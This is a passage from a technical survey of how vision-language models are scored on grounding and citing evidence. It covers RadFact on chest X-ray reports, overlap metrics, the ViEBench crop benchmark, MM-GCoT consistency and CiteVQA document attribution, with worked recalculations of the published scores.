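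3. If the generated sentence has boxes, a program checks whether at least half of their area lies inside the boxes of the evidence sentences.
4. The process runs again in the other direction, testing each reference sentence against the generated report.

Testing the generated sentences gives precision, and testing the reference sentences gives recall. The two can differ because entailment often holds in only one direction. For example, "there is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" entails that consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) is present there, but its presence doesn't entail that it has persisted. Several sentences can also jointly entail a claim, as when one reports fluid on the left and another reports fluid on the right, which together entail that there is fluid on both sides.

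RadFact reports three kinds of precision, each with a matching recall:

- Logical precision is the share of all generated sentences that follow from the reference.
- Grounding precision covers only the sentences that have boxes and follow from the reference. It is the share of these whose boxes pass the area test.
- Spatial precision is the share of all sentences with boxes that follow from the reference and also pass the area test.

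Grounding precision is therefore similar in purpose to $F1_{loc}$, and spatial precision to $F1_{all}$.

The area test is more lenient than an IoU threshold. In the umbrella example, the predicted box has an area of 40,000, of which 22,500 (56%) lies inside the reference box. The box therefore passes the RadFact test, although its IoU is 0.39. If each object in the caption had its own sentence, grounding precision would be 2/2 and spatial precision 2/3. The same caption has an $F1_{all}$ of 1/3, and the difference comes entirely from the overlap rule.

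The test also checks overlap in only one direction. A tiny box anywhere inside the reference box passes the precision test, and a box around the entire image passes the recall test. Each of these boxes usually fails the other test, so grounding precision and recall are only informative together.

### What the scores show about MAIRA-2

Bannur and colleagues tested MAIRA-2 on two sets of grounded reports. They made one, GR-Bench, from private US hospital data. The other, *PadChest-GR*, is a public dataset that Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) built from 4,555 chest X-ray studies at a Spanish hospital. GPT-4 split its original reports into single findings and translated them into English. Fourteen radiologists then checked the studies and drew the boxes, with two working independently on each abnormal finding.

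PadChest-GR has 7,037 sentences about abnormal findings and 3,422 negative ones, such as "no significant findings". Negative sentences have no boxes. Radiologists were also instructed not to draw boxes for diffuse findings if the boxes would cover more than half of the image, and 11.7% of the abnormal findings have no box.

These are MAIRA-2's scores from 2024, in percent:

| RadFact score | GR-Bench precision | GR-Bench recall | PadChest-GR precision | PadChest-GR recall |
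|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 74.1 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 51.4 |
| Grounding | 68.8 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| Spatial | 33.5 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 23.8 |

The spatial scores are lower than those in the other two rows because spatial precision equals grounding precision multiplied by the share of boxed sentences that follow from the reference. On GR-Bench, that share is about 49% (33.5 / 68.8), far below the 74% for all sentences. The same calculation for recall shows that MAIRA-2's reports captured only about 38% of the reference findings that had boxes, compared with 73% of all reference sentences. On PadChest-GR, they captured about 31% and 51%, respectively.

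Most of the gap probably comes from sentences such as "the lungs are clear", which need no box and are true of many patients. MAIRA-2 was much better at these than at the abnormal findings that a doctor would most want to verify. The logical score mixes the two kinds of sentence, so it overstates the accuracy of the sentences that come with boxes.

The grounding scores on GR-Bench also suggest that MAIRA-2 drew its boxes too large, because oversized boxes cover the reference area but extend outside it. A separate test supports this. Bannur and colleagues gave the model each reference report up to a given finding and let it complete only the boxes. Its boxes covered 84.1% of the reference area, but only 68.7% of their own area was inside the reference boxes.

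Grounding precision can rise when a report gets worse. MAIRA-2 normally trains on both ordinary reports and reports with boxes. When Bannur and colleagues removed the ordinary reports from the training of an earlier version, logical precision on GR-Bench fell from 73.5% to 68.9% and logical recall from 72.4% to 64.9%, but grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. They suggest that the weaker model wrote fewer correct sentences but placed the boxes for those sentences correctly more often.

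In the box-completion test, where both models had to locate the same findings, the weaker model's mean IoU was slightly lower, at 58.4% against 60.7%, so its higher grounding precision doesn't mean that it was better at drawing boxes. Its precision was probably higher because the findings it still described correctly were easier to locate. The confidence intervals overlap slightly for both comparisons, so chance may account for part of the differences. But a developer who chose between the two models on grounding precision alone would pick the one with the worse reports. $F1_{loc}$ has the same weakness, since it also leaves out the objects that a model gets wrong.

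### Captions that get misleading scores

The table below applies the joint measures to variations on the umbrella caption. The reference always marks a woman, a red umbrella and a bench. All boxes are perfect unless noted otherwise. The F1 scores pool all the objects, and the RadFact scores treat each object as a separate sentence.

| Caption | $F1_{all}$ | $F1_{loc}$ | Mask recall | RadFact spatial precision | RadFact spatial recall |
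|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, red umbrella (IoU 0.39), invented dog | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Woman only | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| All three objects and an invented dog | 0.86 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All three objects and a real lamp that the reference omits | 0.86 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All three objects, but the umbrella is "blue" | 1 | 1 | probably 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All three objects, but the woman is "a person" | 0.67 | 1 | probably 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

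A caption that mentions only the woman gets a perfect $F1_{loc}$ and perfect spatial precision. Its $F1_{all}$ is also higher than the original caption's. Part of that gain is fair, because the caption no longer mentions the dog, but it also omits the umbrella. Only the recall scores reflect that omission. Mask recall, however, never penalizes a model for naming more objects.

These measures score a true detail that is missing from the reference as if it were invented. A real lamp that the annotators left out has the same effect as an invented dog, because the measures compare the caption with the reference and not with the image. Collecting more references can help. Flickr30k Entities pools the object words from five captions, so the lamp is more likely to be included, but a single caption must then mention everything that five people noticed to get full recall. Coelho de Castro and colleagues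 instead discarded studies whose list of findings was incomplete. That is easier for chest X-rays than for street scenes, because radiologists can largely agree on which findings matter.

**Synonyms.** The F1 scores depend on single words. The ten most frequent object classes in ActivityNet-Entities include "woman", "she", "girl" and "person" as separate classes, so a caption can lose credit for calling a woman a person. A rare synonym such as "parasol" may not be an object class. BERT and the language model in RadFact can recognize words with similar meanings. RadFact also distinguishes between vague and specific words. If the caption is "there is a person" and the reference is "there is a woman", precision is unaffected because the reference implies the caption, but recall falls because the caption leaves out a detail.

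Zhou and colleagues' metric doesn't penalise wrong attributes such as colour, because it reduces each phrase to one word, so "blue umbrella" and "red umbrella" both become "umbrella". Mask recall probably wouldn't penalise a wrong colour either, since two phrases that differ only in colour are likely to pass its similarity threshold of 0.5. RadFact should penalise it, because "blue umbrella" doesn't follow from "red umbrella".

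Annotators for ActivityNet-Entities drew a single box around any group of more than five people or objects. Suppose the box around a group of people is 300 units wide and 300 high, and a model marks one person in it with a box 100 wide and 300 high. The IoU is 0.33, so the word "people" counts as misplaced. If a sentence mentions the same kind of object twice, the F1 scores include only the first mention. In a caption with a red umbrella and a blue one, a model could put the second umbrella's box anywhere without changing its F1 scores.

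Mask recall can be zero for a plural phrase even when every pixel is correct. If the reference has separate masks for two umbrellas of equal size, a single mask that covers both has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with each. That doesn't exceed the threshold, so the recall is 0 out of 2. RadFact avoids this by merging all the boxes for a finding into one area before measuring overlap.

Merging doesn't remove differences in how people draw boxes. In PadChest-GR, radiologists sometimes marked patchy lung disease with many small boxes and sometimes with one large box. A model that draws small boxes inside a large reference box passes on precision but may fail on recall because its boxes cover too little of the reference area.

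Thin objects cause a different problem. The reference box for a pacemaker includes the full length of its wires, so most of the box may contain no part of the device. A small predicted box in an empty corner of the reference box would pass RadFact's precision test without showing any of the device.

### How the scores compare with human judgement

People have checked the text side of these measures more than the boxes. Zhou and colleagues asked judges to compare descriptions of 329 video clips. The judges preferred sentences from the model trained on boxes to sentences from one trained without them by 6.1 percentage points. They rated only sentence quality, so their preference can't confirm that a higher $F1_{loc}$ matches what people see as better box placement.

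Bannur and colleagues compared RadFact with error counts from radiologists in ReXVal, a dataset of radiology reports. They ranked the reports by an F1 score based on logical precision and recall, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.59 with the radiologists' ranking. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about four in five pairs of reports in the same order. The correlation was 0.62 for clinically significant errors. CheXprompt, which uses GPT-4 to estimate the number of errors in a report, agreed more closely with the radiologists. These comparisons didn't involve any boxes.

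A small review suggests that RadFact is stricter than a radiologist. A chest specialist read twenty of MAIRA-2's reports from GR-Bench and accepted 123 of the 135 sentences (91%) without changes. RadFact's logical precision on the full test set was 74.1%. The samples differ and there was only one reviewer, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. A specialist who can see the X-ray can accept a true finding that the reference report omits. RadFact also gives no partial credit. If a generated sentence correctly reports air around a lung but also says it has improved, and the reference doesn't mention improvement, the whole sentence fails. RadFact can also be too lenient. The review found that some reports contradicted themselves, which RadFact cannot detect because it tests one sentence at a time.

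The closest thing to a human benchmark for the boxes is the second set that radiologists drew for PadChest-GR. For the 5,242 findings with two sets of boxes, the median IoU between the sets was only 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably reject many boxes drawn by trained radiologists. Scores also depend on which set became the official one. When at least 80% of one radiologist's marked area lay inside the other's, the selection rules usually made the smaller, more precise set official. A model can therefore lose marks for drawing boxes as loosely as the other radiologist did.

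## When a region counts as support for an answer

A region supports a claim if what it shows gives a viewer good reason to accept the claim, regardless of who picked the region or how the model reached its answer. Overlap scores don't measure this directly, because they compare one region with another, such as a model's box with a radiologist's. Support also depends on what the viewer already knows. For example, if a model says a street photograph was taken in Britain and marks a car driving on the left, the car is weak support because people drive on the left in other countries too. It is no support for a viewer who doesn't know which side of the road people drive on in Britain.

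### Relevance, sufficiency and minimality

A region is relevant if its content makes the claim more or less likely. It is sufficient if a viewer who saw nothing else would have good reason to accept the claim. It is minimal if it has no idle parts, so that cutting any sizeable piece away would weaken the case. For the claim "the woman in black holds a red umbrella", different regions have different combinations of these properties:

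| Region | Relevant | Sufficient | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop sign across the street | no | no | no |
| The red canopy and the empty pavement beside it | yes | no | no |
| The red canopy alone | yes | no | yes |
| The whole photograph | yes | yes | no |
| The woman, her hand and the umbrella | yes | yes | yes |

Minimality is a matter of degree, because a rectangle around a slanting umbrella always includes some background, and a region cut too tightly becomes hard to interpret. An answer can also have more than one minimal region. The boy with his umbrella and the woman with hers are each enough to support "someone is holding an umbrella", but a benchmark with a single reference box would count one of them as wrong.

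A photograph can support each part of a sentence without supporting the whole. The umbrella photograph supports "the boy holds an umbrella" and "one umbrella is red", but not "the boy holds a red umbrella". Vethiappan and colleagues tested a version of their system that judged each part of a statement separately. It accepted the statement if the photograph supported every part and rejected it if the photograph contradicted any part. Compared with judging the statement as a whole, this corrected 468 verdicts on the test set but made 644 correct ones wrong. They attribute the worse result to lost context and to errors on one part carrying through to the final verdict.

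### Claims that no small box can settle

A box around a dog supports "there is a dog". To support "there is no dog", a region has to include every part of the photograph where a dog could appear, which is usually all of it, and be sharp enough for a dog to show up. Even then, it supports only "no dog is visible", since a dog could be hidden behind the sofa. The model should cite the whole image for such an answer rather than return an empty box, because a reader couldn't tell whether an empty box meant that the model had searched the image or had failed to mark anything.

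The answer "There are seven chairs" combines two claims, that there are at least seven and that there are at most seven. Seven boxes support the first claim if each marks a different chair. The second is true only if there is no eighth chair, so its support must include the rest of the image. A model could number the seven boxes and state that the count covers the whole image, so that the reader only has to look for an unmarked chair.

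The evidence for "it is dusk" is spread over the image, in the orange sky, lit windows and long shadows. Each adds some support and none is essential, but all of them could look the same at dawn. Unless the photograph includes something like a station display showing 20:40, even a box around the whole image supports only "the sun is low".

For "the cup is left of the plate", a box around both objects is enough. Two separate boxes also work if the reader sees them on the full image, but two separate crops would not show which object is on the left. "Left" also depends on the viewpoint, because someone sitting across the table would see the cup on the right. No choice of region can settle which viewpoint is meant, so it has to be stated in the claim.

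### When the image contradicts the claim

If the image contradicts a claim, the model should cite what is there instead. This can need a much smaller or larger region than the evidence for the claim would:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no dog | The whole image | A box around a dog |
| There are seven chairs | Seven boxes and the rest of the image | Eight boxes, or fewer than seven and the rest of the image |
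| It is dusk | Sky, lights, shadows and a sign that it is evening | Short shadows or a high sun |
| The cup is left of the plate | Both objects in their positions | Both objects in their positions |

In the last row, the same region settles the question whichever answer is correct. A model can therefore cite the right region for a false claim, and a reader has to look inside the box to check whether the claim is true.

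Evidence that contradicts a statement seems harder to identify than evidence that supports it. In the sample that Vethiappan and colleagues checked against human annotations, the evidence phrase their system extracted matched an annotated phrase for 86.9% of supported statements but only 77.3% of contradicted ones. They explain that contradicting evidence often concerns an absent object or a mismatched attribute. When the phrases matched, the detector's top box was correct slightly more often for contradictions (85.2%, against 82.3%), so detection was apparently no harder for them.

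### ViEBench

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ViEBench, a benchmark that scores the region and the answer together. It has 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution photographs of streets, shops, industrial sites and daily life. Half are perception questions about a visible detail, such as the colour of a child's hat. The other half are reasoning questions, which require combining a visible detail with prior knowledge.

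Annotators drew a box around the "minimal indispensable evidence" for each answer, and senior reviewers checked every case. The boxes cover 0.32% of the image on average for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions. In a 4,000 × 3,000 pixel photograph, a square covering 0.32% of the image would be about 196 pixels wide.

"Indispensable" may be too strong, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which cannot crop, answered 74% of the perception questions correctly, the same share as the newer Qwen3-VL-8B with crops. Models without crops still receive the marked region as part of the full image, though perhaps at reduced resolution. They may also have used other clues or guessed from the options.

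For crop-and-zoom models, the benchmark treats the crop as the region and sorts each case into one of four outcomes. These are the results of five models on the perception questions:

| Model | All correct answers | Right region, right answer | Right region, wrong answer | Wrong region, right answer | Both wrong | Questions with a crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81% | 71% | 4% | 9% | 16% | 93% |
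| DeepEyes | 79% | 41% | 3% | 38% | 18% | 100% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 77% | 54% | 12% | 24% | 11% | 95% |
| Thyme | 77% | 38% | 0% | 44% | 19% | 16% |
| Mini-o3 | 73% | 65% | 10% | 8% | 17% | 97% |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-32B are almost equally accurate, but DeepEyes is about four times as likely to give a correct answer after cropping the wrong region.

Li and colleagues define the four outcomes as if every answer came with a crop, and don't explain how they score an answer without one. They seem to have left such answers out. Thyme's two outcomes with a right answer add up to 82%, although it answered only 77% of the questions correctly. This would make sense if the four shares cover only the 16 questions on which Thyme made a crop, since 6, 0, 7 and 3 cases give exactly the published percentages. Its 44% would then be seven answers, and its 57% for wrong region and right answer on the reasoning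 questions would be four answers out of seven, which is too few to support the paper's conclusion that Thyme's crops are frequently redundant.

The main comparison still holds after this correction. DeepEyes cropped on every question, so its 38% is 38 answers out of 100, while Qwen3-VL-32B's 9% is about 8 out of 93. Mini-o3's results are inconsistent on either reading, because the paper reports that it found the right region in 78% of cases, but the two outcomes with a right region total 75%.

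### What passes as the right region

ViEBench doesn't use IoU. It divides the shared area by the area of the reference box, then by the area of the crop, and keeps the larger result. That is the same as dividing by the smaller of the two areas:

$$\mathrm{IoA}(P, G) = \max\left(\frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}, \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}\right) = \frac{|P \cap G|}{\min(|P|, |G|)}$$

Here $P$ is the crop and $G$ is the reference box. A crop counts as the right region if the score is above 0.5. The two shifted boxes from the earlier example have an IoU of 0.39 but score 0.56, so they pass. A crop of the whole image scores 1, and so does a tiny crop anywhere inside the reference box.

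If the reference box is well drawn, the share of the box that the crop covers roughly measures sufficiency, and the share of the crop that the box fills roughly measures minimality. If only the larger share is kept, a crop needs only one of the two properties to pass. The whole image passes because it is sufficient, although it is not minimal. A crop of one corner of the hat also passes, although it may be neither useful nor sufficient.

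This leniency strengthens the finding about DeepEyes, whose crops missed in 38 of its correct answers even though the test would have accepted the entire photograph. The reference boxes are so small that the crop is usually larger, so a miss usually means that at least half of the marked evidence was outside the crop. IoU with the same threshold could only add misses. However, a crop counted as a miss may have shown other good evidence that the annotators didn't mark.

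A missed crop also doesn't mean that the answer was a guess. When Thyme was asked for the colour of a hat worn by a child in a yellow shirt, it cropped a patch of background but still answered correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that it used the wider image, where the hat was still visible. The answer may therefore have had a sound basis, even though the crop didn't support it.

The gap between DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-32B is less certain, because large crops pass the measure more easily. A model that cut every photograph into quarters and picked one at random would pass on about one question in four. Li and colleagues report that the Qwen3-VL models tend to make large crops that include all of the evidence, while DeepEyes makes tighter ones. Some of the difference between 9% and 38% may therefore reflect crop size rather than how accurately each model locates the evidence. Li and colleagues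 argue that loose crops do no harm, since Qwen3-VL answers well from them. That may be true for the model, but a reader checking the colour of a hat would still have to find the hat in a crop that shows half a street.

Cases with the right region and a wrong answer are also mixed. In some, the crop may show only a fragment of the evidence. In others, the model clearly misread the crop. For instance, Pixel Reasoner made a crop that contained the whole reference box around a child, then described the standing child as sitting. Such failures seem to be more common on reasoning questions than on perception questions. Pixel Reasoner's crops passed about as often on both (64% and 65%), but the share with both the right region and the right answer was 40% on reasoning questions and 54% on perception questions.

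### Consistency between answers and boxes

*Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies the stricter test of an IoU above 0.5. Its dataset, MM-GCoT, has 24,022 examples on 5,033 images. A program links the annotated objects in a photograph by their relations and follows a path through these links. A language model then turns the path into a question. A path from a boy to the woman beside him to her umbrella might become "What colour is the umbrella of the woman next to the boy?", with a box each for the boy, the woman and the umbrella.

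A chain of boxes suits claims about relations because it gives the reader a region for every object involved. However, existing models rarely produce such chains without special training, so the benchmark scores only the last box and the answer, and therefore measures localisation more than support.

The paper's measure of consistency leaves out the questions on which both the answer and the box are wrong:

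$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{\text{both right}}{\text{both right} + \text{only the answer right} + \text{only the box right}}$$

Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model gets both the answer and the box right on 50, only the answer on 25, only the box on 5, and neither on 20. Its consistency is 50 / 80, or 62.5%. This is the same calculation as IoU, applied to two sets of questions instead of two sets of pixels. Consistency therefore can't exceed the lower accuracy divided by the higher. A model that answers well but has never learned to write coordinates will get a low score, whatever its answers are based on.

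The paper tested twelve models with two prompts, one asking for the answer first and the other for the box first. These are the box-first results for two families of models, with sizes in billions of parameters:

| Model | Answer right | Box right | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 29.0% | 68.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.0% | 72.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 9.6% | 75.4% | 9.7% |
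| InternVL2.5 4B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 18.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 56.2% | 40.4% | 32.6% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 61.4% | 59.8% | 48.3% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 58.9% | 47.6% | 37.2% |

In both families, consistency rises with model size but falls at the largest model. The paper concludes that larger models are no less prone to visual hallucination. The result for Qwen2.5-VL 72B is poor evidence for this, because the model placed more boxes correctly than any other but then gave almost no correct answers. On questions that mostly ask whether a statement is true, it scored 23.3%, far below what guessing should achieve. The paper says that the 3B model had trouble following the box-first format, and the 72B model probably did too.

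The answer-first prompt gives a fairer comparison, and with it the 7B model's consistency was still 18.2 points higher than the 72B model's. Papernotes' *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, an unofficial summary of the version later presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, gives similar consistency scores of 56.3% for the 7B model and 38.8% for the 72B model. The two models' answers were about equally accurate, but the 7B model placed 63.5% of its boxes correctly and the 72B model only 39.7%, which explains the gap. The 72B model did much better when it gave the box first, so it can evidently find the objects, and its lower consistency may have more to do with the prompt than with its size.

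Training on MM-GCoT raised the consistency of LLaVA-13B, an older model, from 13.1% with the answer-first prompt to 61.8%. Most of this gain probably comes from learning to draw boxes. The share of correct boxes rose from 12.7% to 67.1%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 70.6% to 76.4%. Given those accuracies, the highest possible consistency rose from 18% to 88%. The paper, however, attributes the gain more to better visual understanding than to better box placement.

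The published figures also allow a check on whether right answers and right boxes tend to occur together. If $a$ is the share of right answers, $b$ the share of right boxes and $c$ the consistency, the share of questions with both right is $c(a+b)/(1+c)$. If answers and boxes were unrelated, it would be about $a \times b$. The table compares the two for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, using the answer-first prompt, and for LLaVA-13B after training:

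| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, both right | Expected if unrelated | Trained LLaVA-13B, both right | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, such as a colour | 55% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| Judgement of a statement | 49% | 49% | 66% | 66% |
| Name of an object | 45% | 37% | 47% | 39% |

Differences of one or two points mean little here. On questions that ask for an object's name, correct answers and correct boxes tend to occur together, presumably because a model that picks the wrong object gets both wrong. On the other two question types, a correct box is almost no evidence that the answer is correct, even after training.

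## Citing the source region in documents and screenshots

In documents, unlike photographs, the evidence for an answer is mostly words and numbers, and it may be spread over several pages. In CiteVQA, the document benchmark that Ma and colleagues released in May 2026, 70% of the essential pieces of evidence are text, 22% are tables and 7% are images. One of its questions is what a supplier's technical lead and programmer will cost a company per hour if it uses every one-year extension in its contract. The full answer draws on a clause that allows up to five extensions and a price table in an appendix. A report may also give the same figure in its summary, in a table and in a footnote, so one claim can have several good sources.

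### Pages, elements and free boxes

A citation can point to a page, a single layout element, or a box drawn anywhere on the page. Pages are the easiest to cite correctly, but the reader still has to search the page for the evidence. In CiteVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro cited 90% of the pages that held essential evidence, but its boxes matched 27% of the essential elements.

An element is a complete paragraph, table, figure or note. CiteVQA takes its elements from a layout parser, MinerU2.5, which draws nearly the same boundaries each time it processes a document. People are less consistent when they draw boxes freely, as they did for ViDoRe V3. SciEGQA required its annotators to agree at an IoU above 0.9 and settled disputes by adjudication. Ma and colleagues consider this too costly for large datasets.

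One advantage of free boxes for a reader is that they can be as small as a single cell. Suppose the price table has ten equal rows and a model marks only the programmer's row. The row is quicker to check than the whole table, but its IoU with the table is 0.1, so an element-based benchmark counts it as a miss. CiteVQA's prompt therefore requires models to cite complete elements, never a single row. The scores measure whether a model can find and outline the right element, which may be much larger than the smallest region that supports the answer.

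### VISA and its training data

Much of this work starts from VISA, a 2024 system that answers questions from page screenshots and draws a box around the source. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, to write the answer and the box coordinates together. According to *DocAttriBench*, the training data has three parts. Wiki-VISA contains about 90,000 questions and answers written by people and linked to elements of web pages. Paper-VISA (100,000 examples) and FineWeb-VISA (60,000) contain questions written by a model.

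To build Paper-VISA, a layout program found the elements of each page, and the pipeline drew a red box around one of them. A model then wrote a question that the contents of the box should answer. Choosing the region first avoids the search for evidence, but the model can still write a question that the region doesn't answer. *DocAttriBench* inspected 100 examples and found at least one of three errors in a third of them: 23 had a box that didn't fit the question and answer, 10 had a hallucinated answer, and 4 had a question that mentioned the red box, which no user would see.

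VISA works on single pages, or on a few pages joined into one image, and does badly on longer input. In *VisProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it without further training on complete scientific papers averaging 18 pages. It scored 7.5 out of 100 for finding the right pages and 0.02 for finding the right regions. The regions in that test can be as small as a sentence, so the result reflects a much harder task as well as the system's limits.

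### How CiteVQA builds its questions

CiteVQA has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, with an average length of 40.6 pages. The documents are in English or Chinese and cover seven domains, including finance, law and medicine. About half of the questions (987) come with a single document. The others come with several, of which one or more contain the evidence. Models built the questions in four steps:

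1. After the parser has divided the documents into elements, an agent based on a model such as Gemini-3-Flash-Preview moves through them and collects related facts in an "evidence package".
2. A model writes a question and answer from the package, following templates that the team derived from existing question sets.
3. Another model must answer the question correctly from the package alone. A separate check removes questions that Qwen3-VL-235B can answer without any document.
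4. A model attempts the question again with one element of the package masked at a time. If it can no longer answer, the masked element becomes "crucial evidence". The pipeline discards questions for which no single element is crucial.

Experts with PhDs reviewed 200 examples and gave the crucial evidence an average rating of 4.91 out of 5.

### Strict Attributed Accuracy

Each tested model reads images of the pages and adds a box after every piece of evidence in its answer. CiteVQA then calculates three scores. Recall (Rec) is the share of crucial elements that a predicted box on the same page matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. For relevance (Rel), Qwen3-VL-235B acts as a judge, looks at the cited regions and rates from 0 to 5 how well they support the answer. The same judge rates the answer (Ans) from 0 to 5 against a reference. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) combines the three:

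$$\text{SAA} = 1 \text{ if } \text{Ans} \geq 4 \text{ and } (\text{Rel} \geq 4 \text{ or } \text{Rec} \geq 0.6), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. These are the results for seven of them, with the answer ratings converted to a 100-point scale:

| Model | Answer score | Strict accuracy | Element recall | Page recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
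| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 45.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 31.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 27.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 31.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answer about equally well, but GPT-5.4 is more than three times as likely to pass the strict test. Ma and colleagues call a correct answer with a wrong citation an "attribution hallucination". On the contract question, for instance, GPT-5.4 gave all ten hourly rates correctly but cited a different price table, which listed $145 where the answer said $170. A reader who checked that citation would wrongly conclude the answer was false.

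Strict accuracy can exceed recall because a citation passes if the judge rates the cited regions 4 or higher, even if its boxes match no crucial element. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, for example, passed the strict test on 76.0% of questions with a recall of only 66.0%. On a question about how much a compound's energy gap widens between two states, Gemini-2.5-Pro answered correctly but matched only half of the crucial evidence. It passed because the judge gave its citations a 4.

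The recall threshold can also lift the strict score, since finding two of three crucial elements is enough to pass. But this can't happen often, because the benchmark has only about 1.6 crucial elements per question (2,969 in total), and when a question has one or two, a response must find them all to reach 0.6. Most of Gemini's excess therefore probably comes from the judge. GPT-5.4's published average recall is 31.0%, so at most 31.0 / 0.6, or 51.7%, of its responses can have reached the recall threshold, and at least 7 of its 59 points depended on the judge's rating alone.

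The judge can credit good evidence missing from the labels, but this makes the strict score less objective. In a check on 200 samples, human experts gave GPT-5.4's citations an average relevance of 2.92 and the judge gave them 3.08. The averages for Gemini-3.1-Pro were 4.03 and 4.12. Similar averages don't show that the experts and the judge agreed on individual cases, where the difference between a 3 and a 4 can decide whether a response passes.

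The answer score is an average rating, so subtracting strict accuracy from it doesn't give the share of correct answers with bad citations. But we can still calculate that Qwen3.6-Plus gave a right answer without an acceptable citation on at least 47% of the questions. Its average rating is about 4.3 out of 5, so at most about 35% of its answers were wrong, which would happen if every wrong answer scored 3 and every right one scored 5. At least 65% were therefore right, but only 17.5% passed the strict test. The same calculation gives no minimum for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, whose ten-point gap could come entirely from wrong answers.

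Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Depending on the model, 35% to 52% were right answers that cited the wrong page or element, and only 1% to 5% were loose boxes around the right element. Most of the rest were wrong answers.

The comparison between commercial and open models is less reliable because they received different inputs. Gemini received the PDFs directly, while most open models received page images no larger than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Halving the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B cut its strict accuracy from 22.5% to 11.8%, but its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. But resolution does not explain the result for Qwen3.6-Plus, which received the same full-size images as GPT-5.4.

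The paper also suggests that better citation might improve answers, because models answer better when they have less to search. Qwen3-VL-8B's answer score rose from 53.3 to 66.7 when it received only the document with the evidence instead of several documents. This gain shows that irrelevant pages hurt the model, but not that writing a citation would have helped it, because the researchers had already found the right document for it.

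### Quoting the evidence instead of writing coordinates

Low scores on CiteVQA may mean that a model can't find the evidence, or only that it can't express a location as four numbers. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tried to separate the two explanations. They used 719 single-document questions from CiteVQA whose source files they could verify, and had six open models cite their evidence in words:

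1. The model writes its answer and a list of exact quotes. For a figure, it quotes the caption or a note.
2. A layout parser divides the whole document into elements.
3. A second program converts every quote and an image of every element into lists of numbers that it can compare for similarity.
4. A matching procedure assigns each quote to a different element, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The element's page and box become the citation.

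Recall was at most 8.1% for every model when citing with coordinates, and rose to between 25.9% and 46.9% with quotes. The share of correct answers without an acceptable citation fell from 82–97% with coordinates to 39–65% with quotes. Answer scores changed by at most 2.3 points for five of the models and fell by 6.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Since the parser and the search program could account for much of this gain, Liu and colleagues tested several alternatives. One moved each predicted box to the element it overlapped most on the page the model had named. Two others searched the document without the quotes, one using only the question and the other using the question and the model's answer. The table gives each method's percent recall. A few values differ slightly from those above because these results include responses that the judge could not score.

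| Model | Written box | Box moved to an element | Search with question | Search with question and answer | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

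Moving the boxes helped only a little, so most of them were not just slightly off. This agrees with the finding that loose boxes cause few failures. Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores of small models to unreliable basic grounding, but a model that boxes the wrong paragraph can often quote the right one, which casts doubt on that explanation.

A model may not have taken its answer from the passage it quotes. For three of the six models, searching with the question and answer found more of the evidence than the quotes did. Liu and colleagues interpret this search as a second way to recover information about location from the model's own words. A simpler explanation is that an answer containing a rare name or number is a good search query, wherever the model got it. The quotes also led to evidence that this search missed, adding 11.1 points of recall. But all of these methods find a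 region that fits the answer without testing whether the answer depended on it.

The method has other limits. It assigns every quote to some element, so even an invented quote gets a plausible box. It cannot cite a chart that has no caption or note. Because the parser's elements don't always match the reference boxes, even perfect quotes would reach only 88.2% recall.

The same procedure can be used to train a model without labelled regions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning on 1,584 questions. A judge compared each answer with the reference and looked at the regions that the search had returned, and the reward was

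$$r = \frac{a}{5} \cdot \frac{e_{rel} + e_{cov}}{10}$$

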